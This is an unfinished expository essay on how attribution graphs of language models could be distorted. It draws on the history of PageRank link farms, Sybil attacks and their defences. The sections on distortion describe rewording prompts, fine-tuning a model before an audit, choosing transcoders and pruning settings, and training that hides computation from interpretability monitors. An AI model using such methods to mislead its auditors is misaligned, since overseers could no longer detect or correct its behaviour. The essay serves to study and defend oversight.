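# How adversaries and trained models can game graph-based explanations of neural networks

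## What graph explanations are and who could distort them

A graph-based explanation of a neural network is a diagram of the internal parts that produced one of the network's outputs. Nodes represent the parts, and arrows represent the effect of one part on another. The complete diagram is usually too large to read, so software scores every part and keeps the ones that matter most to the output. These diagrams belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their results. Those computations come from training, which adjusts the network's weights until it performs well, rather than from code written by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, hypothesize what each one does, and test those hypotheses.

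Much of the interest in such tools comes from AI safety. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. It now works more on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and on monitoring for misalignment that a model never puts into words. The outputs alone may look fine in these cases, so a misleading explanation of the network's internals could do real harm. Somebody might have deliberately made the explanation misleading, or training might have changed the network in a way that the tool handles badly. The scoring step is a particular concern because it resembles PageRank, a web-page score whose manipulation researchers have studied for two decades.

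For language models, the attribution graph is a well-developed diagram of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024). In one of their examples, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", giving the acronym for an invented organisation.

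A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts one token at a time. "DAG" is a single token, so the graph has to explain only one output. At each token of the prompt, the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through its layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

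### Building the graph for one prompt

Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use features, rather than neurons, as the units of their diagrams. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. On the acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts.

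Finding features takes a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the model's MLP layers using few active features at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders that each copied a single layer, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

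$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of that layer's MLP output adds up what all features so far have written to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and on average about 88 of them are active at each token.

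The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder. Without correction, it picks the same next token as the original only about half the time, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the original model's values for the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and for the factors that rescale the residual stream between layers. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

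The two models agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that they reach "DAG" by the same route. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the computation the model performs, is therefore in doubt.

An attribution graph is a map of this local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which hold the corrections for what the transcoder missed. Its edges are direct linear effects. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

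$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's activation times a linear weight. To take invented numbers, if a "Digital" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the letter D is 0.5, the edge is 2. The linear weight itself adds up every route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, whether the route runs straight along the residual stream or passes through attention heads:

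$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J\, W_{enc,t}.$$

Here $J$ is the matrix that maps a small change in the residual stream where $s$ writes to the resulting change where $t$ reads, with all nonlinear parts held fixed.

Without the freezing there would be no such number to compute. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of a "Digital" feature depends on everything else in the prompt. If the feature grows stronger, attention may shift to other tokens and the rescaling factors move too, and there is no single correct way to divide the combined result among its causes. Once those quantities are constants and the transcoder has taken over from the MLPs, nothing lies between one feature and the next except addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. *Circuit tracing* on a model that handles images as well as text works the same way: *Circuit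 Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the frozen model as locally linear around its input. A target's input before its threshold is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

and each source has a definite share of it. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, one backward pass from a target yields all its incoming edges. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, attach the necessary condition: the values are exact given the attention patterns and the rescaling factors.

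Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, summed over all direct and indirect paths, and discards the low-ranking ones. With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes may remain.

People do most of the remaining steps by hand. They read the texts on which a feature is most active, look at the tokens it promotes, and write a label. Then they group features that play the same role on this prompt into a supernode. The three "Digital" features go into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed, and they call the process "inherently somewhat subjective".

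The finished diagram has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position. Those features activate a group of "say DAG" features, which raises the logit of the "DAG" token. Features for being inside an acronym and for the N already after the bracket also promote "DAG". A circuit is a subgraph like this one that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. They use the term loosely, and Hanna and colleagues apply "feature circuit" to the whole attribution graph.

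Because the graph describes a stand-in, researchers have to test it on the original model. They usually perturb the model by reversing the sign of a supernode's activations, then measure the downstream effects. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

Such a result is stronger evidence when the cause and effect are further apart in the graph. With attention frozen, a direct edge will almost certainly pass, because the weights that define the edge also transmit the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and treat effects further along a path as the real test. The strength of the perturbation also matters. Reversing the one feature that promotes A in the second position changed the output only slightly, and the researchers had to push it five times as hard to see a clear effect.

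### What the method leaves out

The largest deliberate omission comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph shows which information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In the acronym example, the graph shows almost no influence from the word "National" on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly helps shape the attention patterns, an effect the method cannot detect. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows only that the answer "B" traces back to the letter B in the prompt, not how the model identified the correct option.

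Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is a product of two residual streams, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. They expand both into features and list the pairs that contribute most. The drawback is that effects passing through the MLPs are no longer linear, because their version draws its features from the residual stream instead of from a transcoder. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now also offers graphs with separate nodes for attention, a design by the research group OpenMOSS.

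Error nodes are the other built-in gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. If an error node contributed most of the push towards "DAG", a reader would learn that something at a given layer and token mattered, but not what it was or where it came from.

By default, the graph also omits inactive features, including any that mattered because something suppressed them. Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from five organisations that had reproduced or extended the method, call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, the acronym graph shows how the model got "DAG" from this one name, but not how it abbreviates names in general.

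Research on explaining graph neural networks (GNNs) uses similar terms for something different. A GNN is a model whose *input* is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A GNN explainer picks out the part of that input responsible for a prediction, such as the cluster of atoms that led the model to classify the molecule as toxic. The nodes of an attribution graph are mostly parts of the model's computation rather than parts of its input, which may be ordinary text. Attacks on GNN explainers are therefore evidence about attribution graphs only by analogy.

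### Four ways to distort a graph

A graph is distorted when it leads readers to a false belief about the model's computation while the behaviour they can check stays the same. A changed graph isn't necessarily distorted, because the graph should change if the model now computes "DAG" differently. Distortion can happen in four ways, which differ in what someone controls and in what must stay the same for the distortion to go unnoticed.

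*Altering the input.* A user who writes the prompt controls its wording but not the weights, the transcoder or the pruning settings. The rewording must also preserve the output being explained, so the model must still answer "DAG", or still refuse, or still comply. The user can change which features are active and how much of the computation falls to error nodes. An accidental case suggests that this is feasible. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, which was meant to keep the model from refusing and not to affect the graph. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

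*Fine-tuning the model before an audit.* A model provider controls the weights, so it can use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to change a model's explanations while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The provider has a much broader constraint than a user, because it must preserve outputs on every input that an auditor or customer might try. If the auditor keeps control of the tool, it matters whether they reuse an old transcoder or train a new one on the altered model. Suppose the provider wanted to hide the role of "Analytics" in the acronym. It could keep the model's dependence on that word but move it somewhere the graph does not explain, such as the attention patterns or the error nodes. This would be dishonest, whereas removing the dependence would be an honest change.

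A provider can distort an explanation through its choice of explaining tool, without changing the model or any output. The provider controls the transcoder, the pruning threshold, the grouping and the selection of prompts, and only has to satisfy whatever quality check the auditor applies. These choices can change the graph considerably. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. For an acronym prompt, lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27, while the score for how completely it accounts for the important nodes' inputs fell from 0.87 to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues say their own default threshold is arbitrary.

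Whoever builds the graph can choose even its basic unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly on MLP neurons and find that about a hundred of them are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons, and finds that replacement models built from neurons match the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders do. A provider could therefore pick the unit that gives the picture it prefers and defend the choice on credible technical grounds, which makes this kind of distortion hard to police. The same problem is familiar from fairwashing, which means producing explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

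Training can distort a graph explanation even when nobody intends it to. A developer controls the training data and the reward, and wants good performance. The reward can keep the scored behaviour fixed while the computation that produces it changes, possibly into forms that a transcoder reproduces badly. The pressure on the explanation is more direct if the developer also rewards the model for an explanation that looks clean, because training can then improve the explanation without improving the underlying computation. Overseers already face a related problem with written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for anyone reading that text to catch.

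## How PageRank and reputation systems were gamed

PageRank scores each page in a network of links by how often someone clicking links at random would visit it. Lawrence Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues described it in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), and Google built its search engine on it. Like PageRank, node influence, which determines what a pruned attribution graph keeps, is a sum over paths. Spammers attacked PageRank because a high place in search results is worth money. Researchers have since worked out why the attacks succeeded and what defenses against them sacrifice.

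### The random surfer

Imagine someone surfing the web without any purpose. At each step, with probability $c$, they click a random link on the current page. Otherwise they get bored and jump to a random page anywhere on the web, which counts as a restart. The usual value of $c$, called the damping factor, is 0.85, so the surfer restarts about once every seven steps. The PageRank of a page is the share of time they spend there in the long run. On a web of $N$ pages, page $j$ has the score

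$$p_j = c \sum_{i \to j} \frac{p_i}{\text{out}(i)} + \frac{1-c}{N},$$

where the sum runs over the pages that link to $j$, and $\text{out}(i)$ is the number of links on page $i$. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a high-scoring page is usually worth more than one from an obscure page. The last term comes from restarts. Every page gets it, including a page that nobody links to, whose whole score is $0.15/N$. An average page has about $1/N$.

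According to Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, Page and Brin wanted to measure the long-run behaviour of a surfer who only follows links. That quantity is not well defined on the real web, so they used restarts to approximate it on any graph. They spread the restarts evenly over all pages, which made the score easy to attack.

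The original PageRank paper uses the phrase "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests" in a passage on personalised versions of the score, whose restarts go to a few chosen pages. *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (Gayo-Avello, 2010) contrasts this phrase with weaknesses found later. PageRank in general was also considered robust. It measures importance across the whole web, so people expected changes to a few links to have little effect.

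In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) tested how well PageRank resisted spam on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They ranked the sites by PageRank, divided the list into 20 brackets with equal shares of the total score, and inspected 50 random sites from each. Almost 20% of the sites they could classify in the second-highest bracket were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth. The samples were small, but a robust score should have kept almost all spam out of the top two brackets, which together held only 751 sites.

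### The best possible link farm

A link farm is a set of pages built to raise the PageRank of a target page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out the best link farm for a spammer with one target and $k$ other pages, which they call boosting pages. They had already seen spammers use all the techniques they analyzed, and they calculated how much a spammer gained from each one.

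In the best farm, every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else, and the target links only to boosting pages. The spammer may also get some links from outside, for example by posting on an unmoderated message board, and points all of these at the target. Let $L$ be the score that arrives through them, before damping. A boosting page gets its restart allowance plus its share of what the target passes on:

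$$p_{\text{boost}} = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,p_{\text{target}}}{k}.$$

The target gets its own allowance, everything the boosting pages pass on, and the outside score:

$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\,(k\,p_{\text{boost}} + L).$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[cL + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right].$$

Suppose $c = 0.85$ and the spammer has 1,000 boosting pages but no links from other people's pages. The target then scores $851/(1.85N)$, or $460/N$, which is about 3,070 times the score of an unlinked page and 460 times that of an average one.

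Part of the gain comes from the new pages' restart scores. Each new page receives $0.15/N$ and passes 85% of it to the target, so 1,000 pages contribute $127.5/N$. The target's own restart score brings the total to $127.65/N$. The rest of the gain comes from the loop between the target and its boosting pages, which returns $c^2$, or about 72%, of the target's score after two clicks, then 72% of that, and so on. Summing this series multiplies the total by $1/(1-c^2)$, or about 3.6, which gives the target a score of about $460/N$.

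The same reasoning explains why no other layout does better. A link to an outside page sends score out of the farm. A link between two boosting pages adds a click before the score reaches the target, and every click loses 15%. The farm's total score is no more than 1,001 average pages would have, $1001/N$, but this layout puts 46% of it on the target.

Outside links help spammers but aren't essential. One link from an average page that links nowhere else contributes $L = 1/N$, which by the formula is worth about seven boosting pages. A spammer who can't get that link can make about seven more pages instead.

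Spammers can also cooperate. Suppose two spammers have 1,000 boosting pages each. If they link their targets to each other and delete the links from the targets back to the boosting pages, each target's score rises from $460/N$ to $851/N$. The boosting pages drop to the minimum score of $0.15/N$, and the score the targets used to pass back to them now circulates between the two targets. Both spammers gain even if one farm is much smaller.

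Spam can be hard to spot from the links alone. Groups of hobbyists had long joined their sites into "web rings", in which each site links to the next, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina analyse the same structure as a way for larger groups of spammers to cooperate. The links may be identical in the two cases, and the graph doesn't record why people made them.

### Fake identities in reputation systems

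Users of online markets and file-sharing networks have a similar problem, because they have to decide whether to deal with strangers. A reputation system helps by collecting ratings from past dealings and turning them into a score for each user. The ratings form a graph, with users as nodes and trust as links. One system, EigenTrust, runs PageRank on this graph, with restarts at a set of users the operators trust.

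In a Sybil attack, one person creates many fake identities to gain weight in a system that scores identities. A link farm is much the same attack with web pages in place of user accounts, a connection Gayo-Avello notes.

The obvious use of Sybils is self-promotion. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) simulated a market using EigenTrust in which attackers exchanged positive ratings with their own fake accounts. One Sybil measurably raised the attacker's score, and 50 Sybils more than doubled it. The proportional gain was about the same whether or not the attacker was a trusted user. EigenTrust's designers had described it as resistant to this kind of collusion.

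Slander means lowering other people's scores. It is easy in a system that averages ratings, because an attacker can give everyone else a zero. Scores like PageRank have no negative links, so an attacker can only withhold endorsements it would otherwise give. EigenTrust treats distrust as no opinion, which rules out direct slander. But Traupman points out that a user who cheats fairly often can then keep gaining score, because only the successful deals count.

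An attacker can also escape a bad record by starting again under a new name. In Traupman's version, the attacker gives its Sybils some of its own reputation, lets them cheat, and discards each one after its first bad rating. The most dangerous attackers are the trusted users on whom EigenTrust depends. A trusted user's Sybils started with about nine times the reputation of other attackers' Sybils, and creating them lowered the trusted user's own score by only about 5%.

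### Why treating everyone alike fails

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation system can be Sybil-proof, except for trivial ones, such as a system that gives everybody the same score. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and would stay the same if all the users swapped names. PageRank with even restarts is symmetric.

The proof works by copying the entire network. Suppose a market has 100 users, with Ann ranked first and Bob 60th. Bob creates 100 fake accounts and makes them rate one another exactly as the real users do. Ann's double then has the same position in the fake network as Ann has in the real one, so a symmetric system must give them the same score. Bob now controls an account that ties with the best honest user, even though no honest user has rated it.

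Farach-Colton and colleagues use the same construction for web rankings. If all the scores add up to 1, one of the two copies must receive at least half. Nothing in the graph shows which copy is the original, so that share may well go to the spammer, who has paid nothing for it. Ruling this out requires outside information about which nodes are real.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, call the theorem's standard of resistance very strong, because any improvement in rank, however small, counts as a failure. The theorem also assumes that identities are free, whereas a market can charge for new accounts or demand proof of identity. Traupman doubts, though, that honest newcomers would still join if the fee were high enough to deter cheats. Bob also succeeds only if he can do business as Ann's double. These are reasonable objections to the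 theorem as a description of real attacks, but PageRank is still vulnerable because a thousand easily made pages are enough to game it, without copying the web.

The proof doesn't apply to scores measured from a trusted node. Suppose each rating is a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and a user's reputation is the maximum flow that can reach them from a node known to be honest. If honest users have given Bob three units of trust in total, no more than three units can enter the part of the network that he controls. Adding a thousand Sybils doesn't raise that limit, however he connects them. The copying trick also fails, because no pipes lead from the trusted node to the duplicate network.

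Flow scores can still be gamed because the system calculates each user's flow separately. Bob could give a thousand Sybils three units *each* and use them up one at a time. He can also lower the scores of people whose trust reaches them through him by cutting them off. Flow scores are also slow to compute. In 2007 the fastest general method took time proportional to $nm\log(n^2/m)$ for $n$ users and $m$ ratings, and Traupman saw no evidence that a faster approximation would work on a network the size of the web.

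Whether a system counts as Sybil-proof depends a good deal on the definition. Sven Seuken and David Parkes proved in 2011 that no system meeting three plausible requirements can prevent a particularly profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* tightens their definition of a profitable attack and finds that the impossibility result no longer holds. It also sets out new conditions for resistance that are more demanding than Cheng and Friedman's.

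### Starting from pages that people have checked

PageRank lets the surfer restart at any page, and the simplest repair is to restrict those restarts. TrustRank, by Gyöngyi and colleagues, uses the same equation but restarts the surfer only at seed pages that a human expert has approved. A link farm that no outside page links to then scores zero, whatever its size. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so a surfer who starts from good pages should mostly stay among them.

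To find seeds, the researchers first ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which gives high scores to sites from which a surfer can reach much of the web. Many of the highest-ranked sites were spam sites that had copied the whole of the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of links. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 sites and removed those not listed in any major web directory, which left about 7,900. One researcher then examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all controlled by an identifiable body such as a university, a government agency or a company.

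With these 178 seeds, the top five TrustRank brackets contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bracket fell by seven brackets on average. This is a large improvement over PageRank for such a short seed list, measured on the same sample of sites. The researcher who chose the seeds also decided which sampled sites were spam, and the paper acknowledges that this may have introduced bias.

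The method also has drawbacks. The manual evaluations took weeks. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they could not receive any trust, and an honest new site among them got the same score of zero as a link farm. The method also gives spammers a reason to get links from trusted sites. They post links on message boards or set up a "honey pot", a page that has something useful on it, such as copies of software manuals, along with hidden links to spam. When people link to the manuals, trust from their sites passes through the page to the spam.

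Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, with Pavel Berkhin, later used trusted pages in a different way, to estimate a page's *spam mass*, the part of its PageRank that comes from spam. The method compares the ordinary score $p$ with a score $p'$ that counts only restarts at a large core of known good pages, scaled up because the core is just a sample of the good web. The relative spam mass is

$$1 - \frac{p'}{p}.$$

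A page with an ordinary score of $10/N$, of which $8/N$ traces back to the core, has a relative mass of 0.2. The target of the isolated farm above has a score of $460/N$, none of it from the core, so its relative mass is 1. A high score with a high relative mass is suspicious, and it can expose a farm even if nobody has looked at any of its pages. But a legitimate community that the core misses, perhaps because it writes in another language, would look just like a farm.

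### Taking away the reward for loops

Trusted restarts remove the free allowance, but a page that gets some trust from a hijacked link can still multiply that trust by up to 3.6 by sending it round a loop. Hopcroft and Sheldon therefore propose scoring a page $v$ by the probability $h(v)$ that a surfer who has just restarted reaches $v$ before restarting again. They call this a hitting-time score, because it determines the average time the surfer takes to hit $v$. The links on $v$, including any that form a loop, can't affect the score, because the surfer can follow them only after reaching $v$.

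The new score is closely related to the old one. Rearranging Hopcroft and Sheldon's main theorem gives

$$p_v = \frac{(1-c)\,h(v)}{1 - r(v)},$$

where $r(v)$ is the probability that a surfer who leaves $v$ comes back before restarting. Honest pages mostly have a small $r(v)$, and for them PageRank and hitting time nearly agree. In the link farm, $r(v)$ is $c^2$, or 0.72, which is where the factor of 3.6 came from. Creating just one partner page and linking it both ways is enough to get it.

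Hitting time shrinks the farm target's advantage over an unlinked page from about 3,070 times to 851 times. The surfer may start on the target itself, or start on one of the 1,000 boosting pages and reach the target with probability 0.85, so the target's $h$ is $851/N$, while an unlinked page's is $1/N$. The loop no longer raises the target's score, but restarts on the boosting pages still do.

Hopcroft and Sheldon give a general bound. If a share $\rho$ of all restarts lands on an attacker's Sybils, the attacker's score can rise from $h$ to at most

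$$(1-\rho)\,h + \rho.$$

They argue that the web is so big that an attacker would need a great many Sybils to make $\rho$ substantial. That is true for anyone trying to overtake a famous site, but ordinary pages have such tiny scores that a thousand Sybils can lift one of them far above its neighbours.

Slander has tighter limits. By changing its own links, a page can remove only the part of another page's score that came from surfers passing through the first page. It therefore can't use slander to overtake a page with at least twice its score. With the usual damping factor, it can catch up with at most 13 pages whose scores are at least 50% higher than its own. To provide these guarantees, the method needs a batch of simulated random walks from every page in addition to one PageRank calculation.

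If restarts go only to trusted nodes and loops also don't count, Sybils should have nothing left to exploit. Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) confirmed this in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* by working out the best attack on each of five scores. In the personalised versions, the surfer always restarts at the user asking for the score.

| Score | Best use of Sybils | What the Sybils bring |
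|---|---|---|
| PageRank | As many as possible, each linked both ways with the attacker | Free restarts and loops |
| Personalised PageRank | One, linked both ways | A loop |
| Hitting time | As many as possible, each linking to the attacker | Free restarts |
| Personalised hitting time | None | Nothing |
| Average rating | As many as possible, each giving the attacker top marks | Extra votes |

In every case the attacker also stops endorsing other people, or gives them zeros if the system averages ratings. Under personalised hitting time this is the only manipulation left, and its benefit is negligible. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which users cheated whenever it benefited them. In these simulations, personalised hitting time separated good users from bad ones better than any of the other scores, and it beat ordinary hitting time by more than the researchers expected.

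Their proof assumes that honest users never endorse a Sybil. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that winning trust for a fake account should be about as hard as winning it for a real one, and no more useful. Personalisation also gives every user different scores, which is natural in a marketplace but a big change for a search engine meant to produce a single measure of each page's importance.

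### Resistance against accuracy

A score can be impossible to manipulate and still be useless. Farach-Colton and colleagues give the example of SuperTrust, a ranking that gives points to trusted pages and zero to everything else. Spammers can't manipulate it, but it can't rank the rest of the web. The researchers define one measure for resistance and another for accuracy to make this trade-off precise.

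*Spam resistance* compares what a spammer pays with what the spammer gets. In their model, new pages are free and trusted pages are not for sale. All other existing pages have a price, and the prices add up to 1, as do the scores. A ranking has spam resistance $\sigma$ if the prices can be set so that

$$\frac{\text{price of the pages bought}}{\text{total score of the spammer's pages}} \ge \sigma$$

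for every possible attack. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, for instance, capturing 10% of the total score costs at least 5% of the price of everything on sale. PageRank with even restarts has a spam resistance of zero, because a link farm costs nothing in this model.

*Distortion* measures accuracy. Restarts were supposed to approximate the ranking produced by a surfer who only follows links, and distortion is the factor by which a ranking differs from that one on the pages that matter in it. PageRank can do badly here too, for the same reason. Suppose someone replaces a link from page A to page B with a thousand two-step detours through new pages. A surfer who only follows links still ends up at B almost as often as before. But PageRank's surfer can also restart at any of the new pages and usually goes from there to B, so B's PageRank goes up.

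Personalised PageRank, with all restarts at one trusted page, is much harder to spam. New pages have no score to pass on, so the spammer has to buy pages that the surfer already visits. But the trusted page and its neighbours get far more score than they should. With a damping factor of 0.85, the trusted page gets at least 15% of the total, even if it is obscure.

Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest calculating personalised PageRanks from several trusted pages that are far apart, giving each page the lowest of its scores, and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. If a page scores 0.2 from a nearby trusted page and 0.01 from a distant one, it gets 0.01 before rescaling. A high score from one trusted page therefore doesn't help unless the page also scores highly from all the others. With $k$ trusted pages, the combined ranking keeps the spam resistance of a single personalised PageRank to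 within a factor of about $3k$. The number of trusted pages needed for low distortion grows only with the logarithm of the total number of pages.

The accuracy guarantee depends on fast mixing, the strong assumption that a surfer following links soon reaches any part of the network from any starting point. Earlier defences against Sybils on social networks also relied on it. *SoK*, a survey of those defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, found that real social networks tend to lack this property. They consist of close-knit communities with relatively few links between them.

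The earlier defences assumed that fake accounts can easily befriend each other but have trouble befriending real people. Few links should therefore connect the honest region to the Sybil region, and a random walk that starts at an honest user should rarely cross between them. But if honest communities are only loosely connected, a walk also rarely leaves the community where it started, and honest users in other communities look like Sybils.

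Alvisi and colleagues also tested what happens when fake accounts befriend real users. They took a network of 63,392 Facebook users from New Orleans, attached an exact copy of it as the Sybil region, and added friendships between the two. Then they estimated the conductance, which is the share of links leading out of the most isolated group in the network. With about 8,000 added friendships, conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a clear sign that something was wrong. With about 81,000, it was back at 0.020, and this measure could no longer detect the attack. The original network had about 817,000 friendships, so the attacker needed to add roughly one for every ten already there.

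The survey describes real Sybil attacks on RenRen, a Chinese social network, that were very crude but defeated the most sophisticated defences because they didn't look like the attacks in the theory. Alvisi and colleagues recommend the more modest goal of giving each user a white-list of trustworthy accounts from their own part of the network, ranked by personalised PageRank. Simple separate checks should catch the crude attacks first.

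By 2005, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, search engines usually combined several ranking algorithms to order their results, so a link farm that inflated a page's PageRank had manipulated only one of those algorithms. Search companies also employed people to look for spam pages, which the engine then stopped crawling and removed from its index. Gyöngyi and colleagues call this process slow and very expensive, but critical to the quality of the results.

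Unlike a better formula, removing pages changes the cost of an attack. Farach-Colton and colleagues give the example of a search engine that assigns someone to watch a valuable page and remove it from the index if a spammer seems to have acquired it. The page is then risky to buy, even though its score has not changed. Removal also makes a farm more expensive to run. Boosting pages are free in the model, but a spammer who loses a thousand of them has to pay for new domain names and hosting before starting again.

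## Which of those attacks work on attribution graphs

Link farms and ordinary Sybil attacks would not work on an attribution graph, because they exploit restarts and loops. Node influence, the score used to decide which nodes survive pruning, has neither. But trusted starting pages protect a ranking only if the links on nearby pages are honest, and in an attribution graph every edge comes from the model under examination and the transcoder that describes it. Someone who controls either one can push an important node out of the graph without changing the model's output, by adding large effects that cancel each other or by splitting the node into small pieces.

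Both tricks follow from the definition of the score, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to exploit the score in a real language model. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model to distort its attribution graphs, although researchers have done something similar to circuits in vision models.

### From edges to a score

Ameisen and colleagues start from the edge weights $A_{s \to t}$, the direct effect of each source $s$ on each target $t$. They take absolute values, so that an effect of −3 counts as much as one of +3, and divide each by the total for its target:

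$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

Each entry is now a share, and the shares of all the inputs to a node sum to 1. A feature can also act on the output through other features. The strength of such a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ adds up all the two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ all the three-step paths, and so on. The sum over every length is

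$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A graph can explain several candidate outputs at once, so the last step weights each output $o$ by the probability $p_o$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{influence}(n) = \sum_o p_o\, B_{on}.$$

By default, Hanna and colleagues' library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number makes up 95% of the probability.

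As written, the published pseudocode does not compute this score. It puts targets in rows and sources in columns, as the formulas above do, but it multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities from the right instead of the left. That product counts paths that begin at an output, and since no edges leave an output, every node would score zero. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, uses the same score for a single target and labels the source and target of every entry, which removes the ambiguity.

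Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to about 80% of the total influence. The pseudocode keeps nodes as long as their running total is at most 80%, while Hanna and Ameisen keep the fewest top nodes that reach 80%. The difference is a single node near the bottom of the list in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it can determine whether the main cause appears in a graph with a few dominant nodes.

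A second pass prunes the edges. An edge's score is its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and the software keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Together, the two passes typically cut the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

### A walk backwards from the output

A node's influence score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through that node. The walk chooses each step with a probability equal to the edge's share and stops at a node with no inputs, which is either a prompt token or an error node. The entry of $A^k$ for an output and a node is the probability that the walk is at that node after $k$ steps. The walk can never visit a node twice, so summing these probabilities over $k$ gives the node's influence.

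Take the acronym prompt, with invented numbers. Suppose "DAG" gets 6 from a "say DAG" feature and 2 directly from a "Digital" feature, while "say DAG" itself gets 3 from "Digital" and 1 from "Group". The walker goes from the output to "say DAG" with probability 0.75 and straight to "Digital" with probability 0.25. From "say DAG", they go on to "Digital" three times out of four. The influence of "Digital" is therefore

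$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.81,$$

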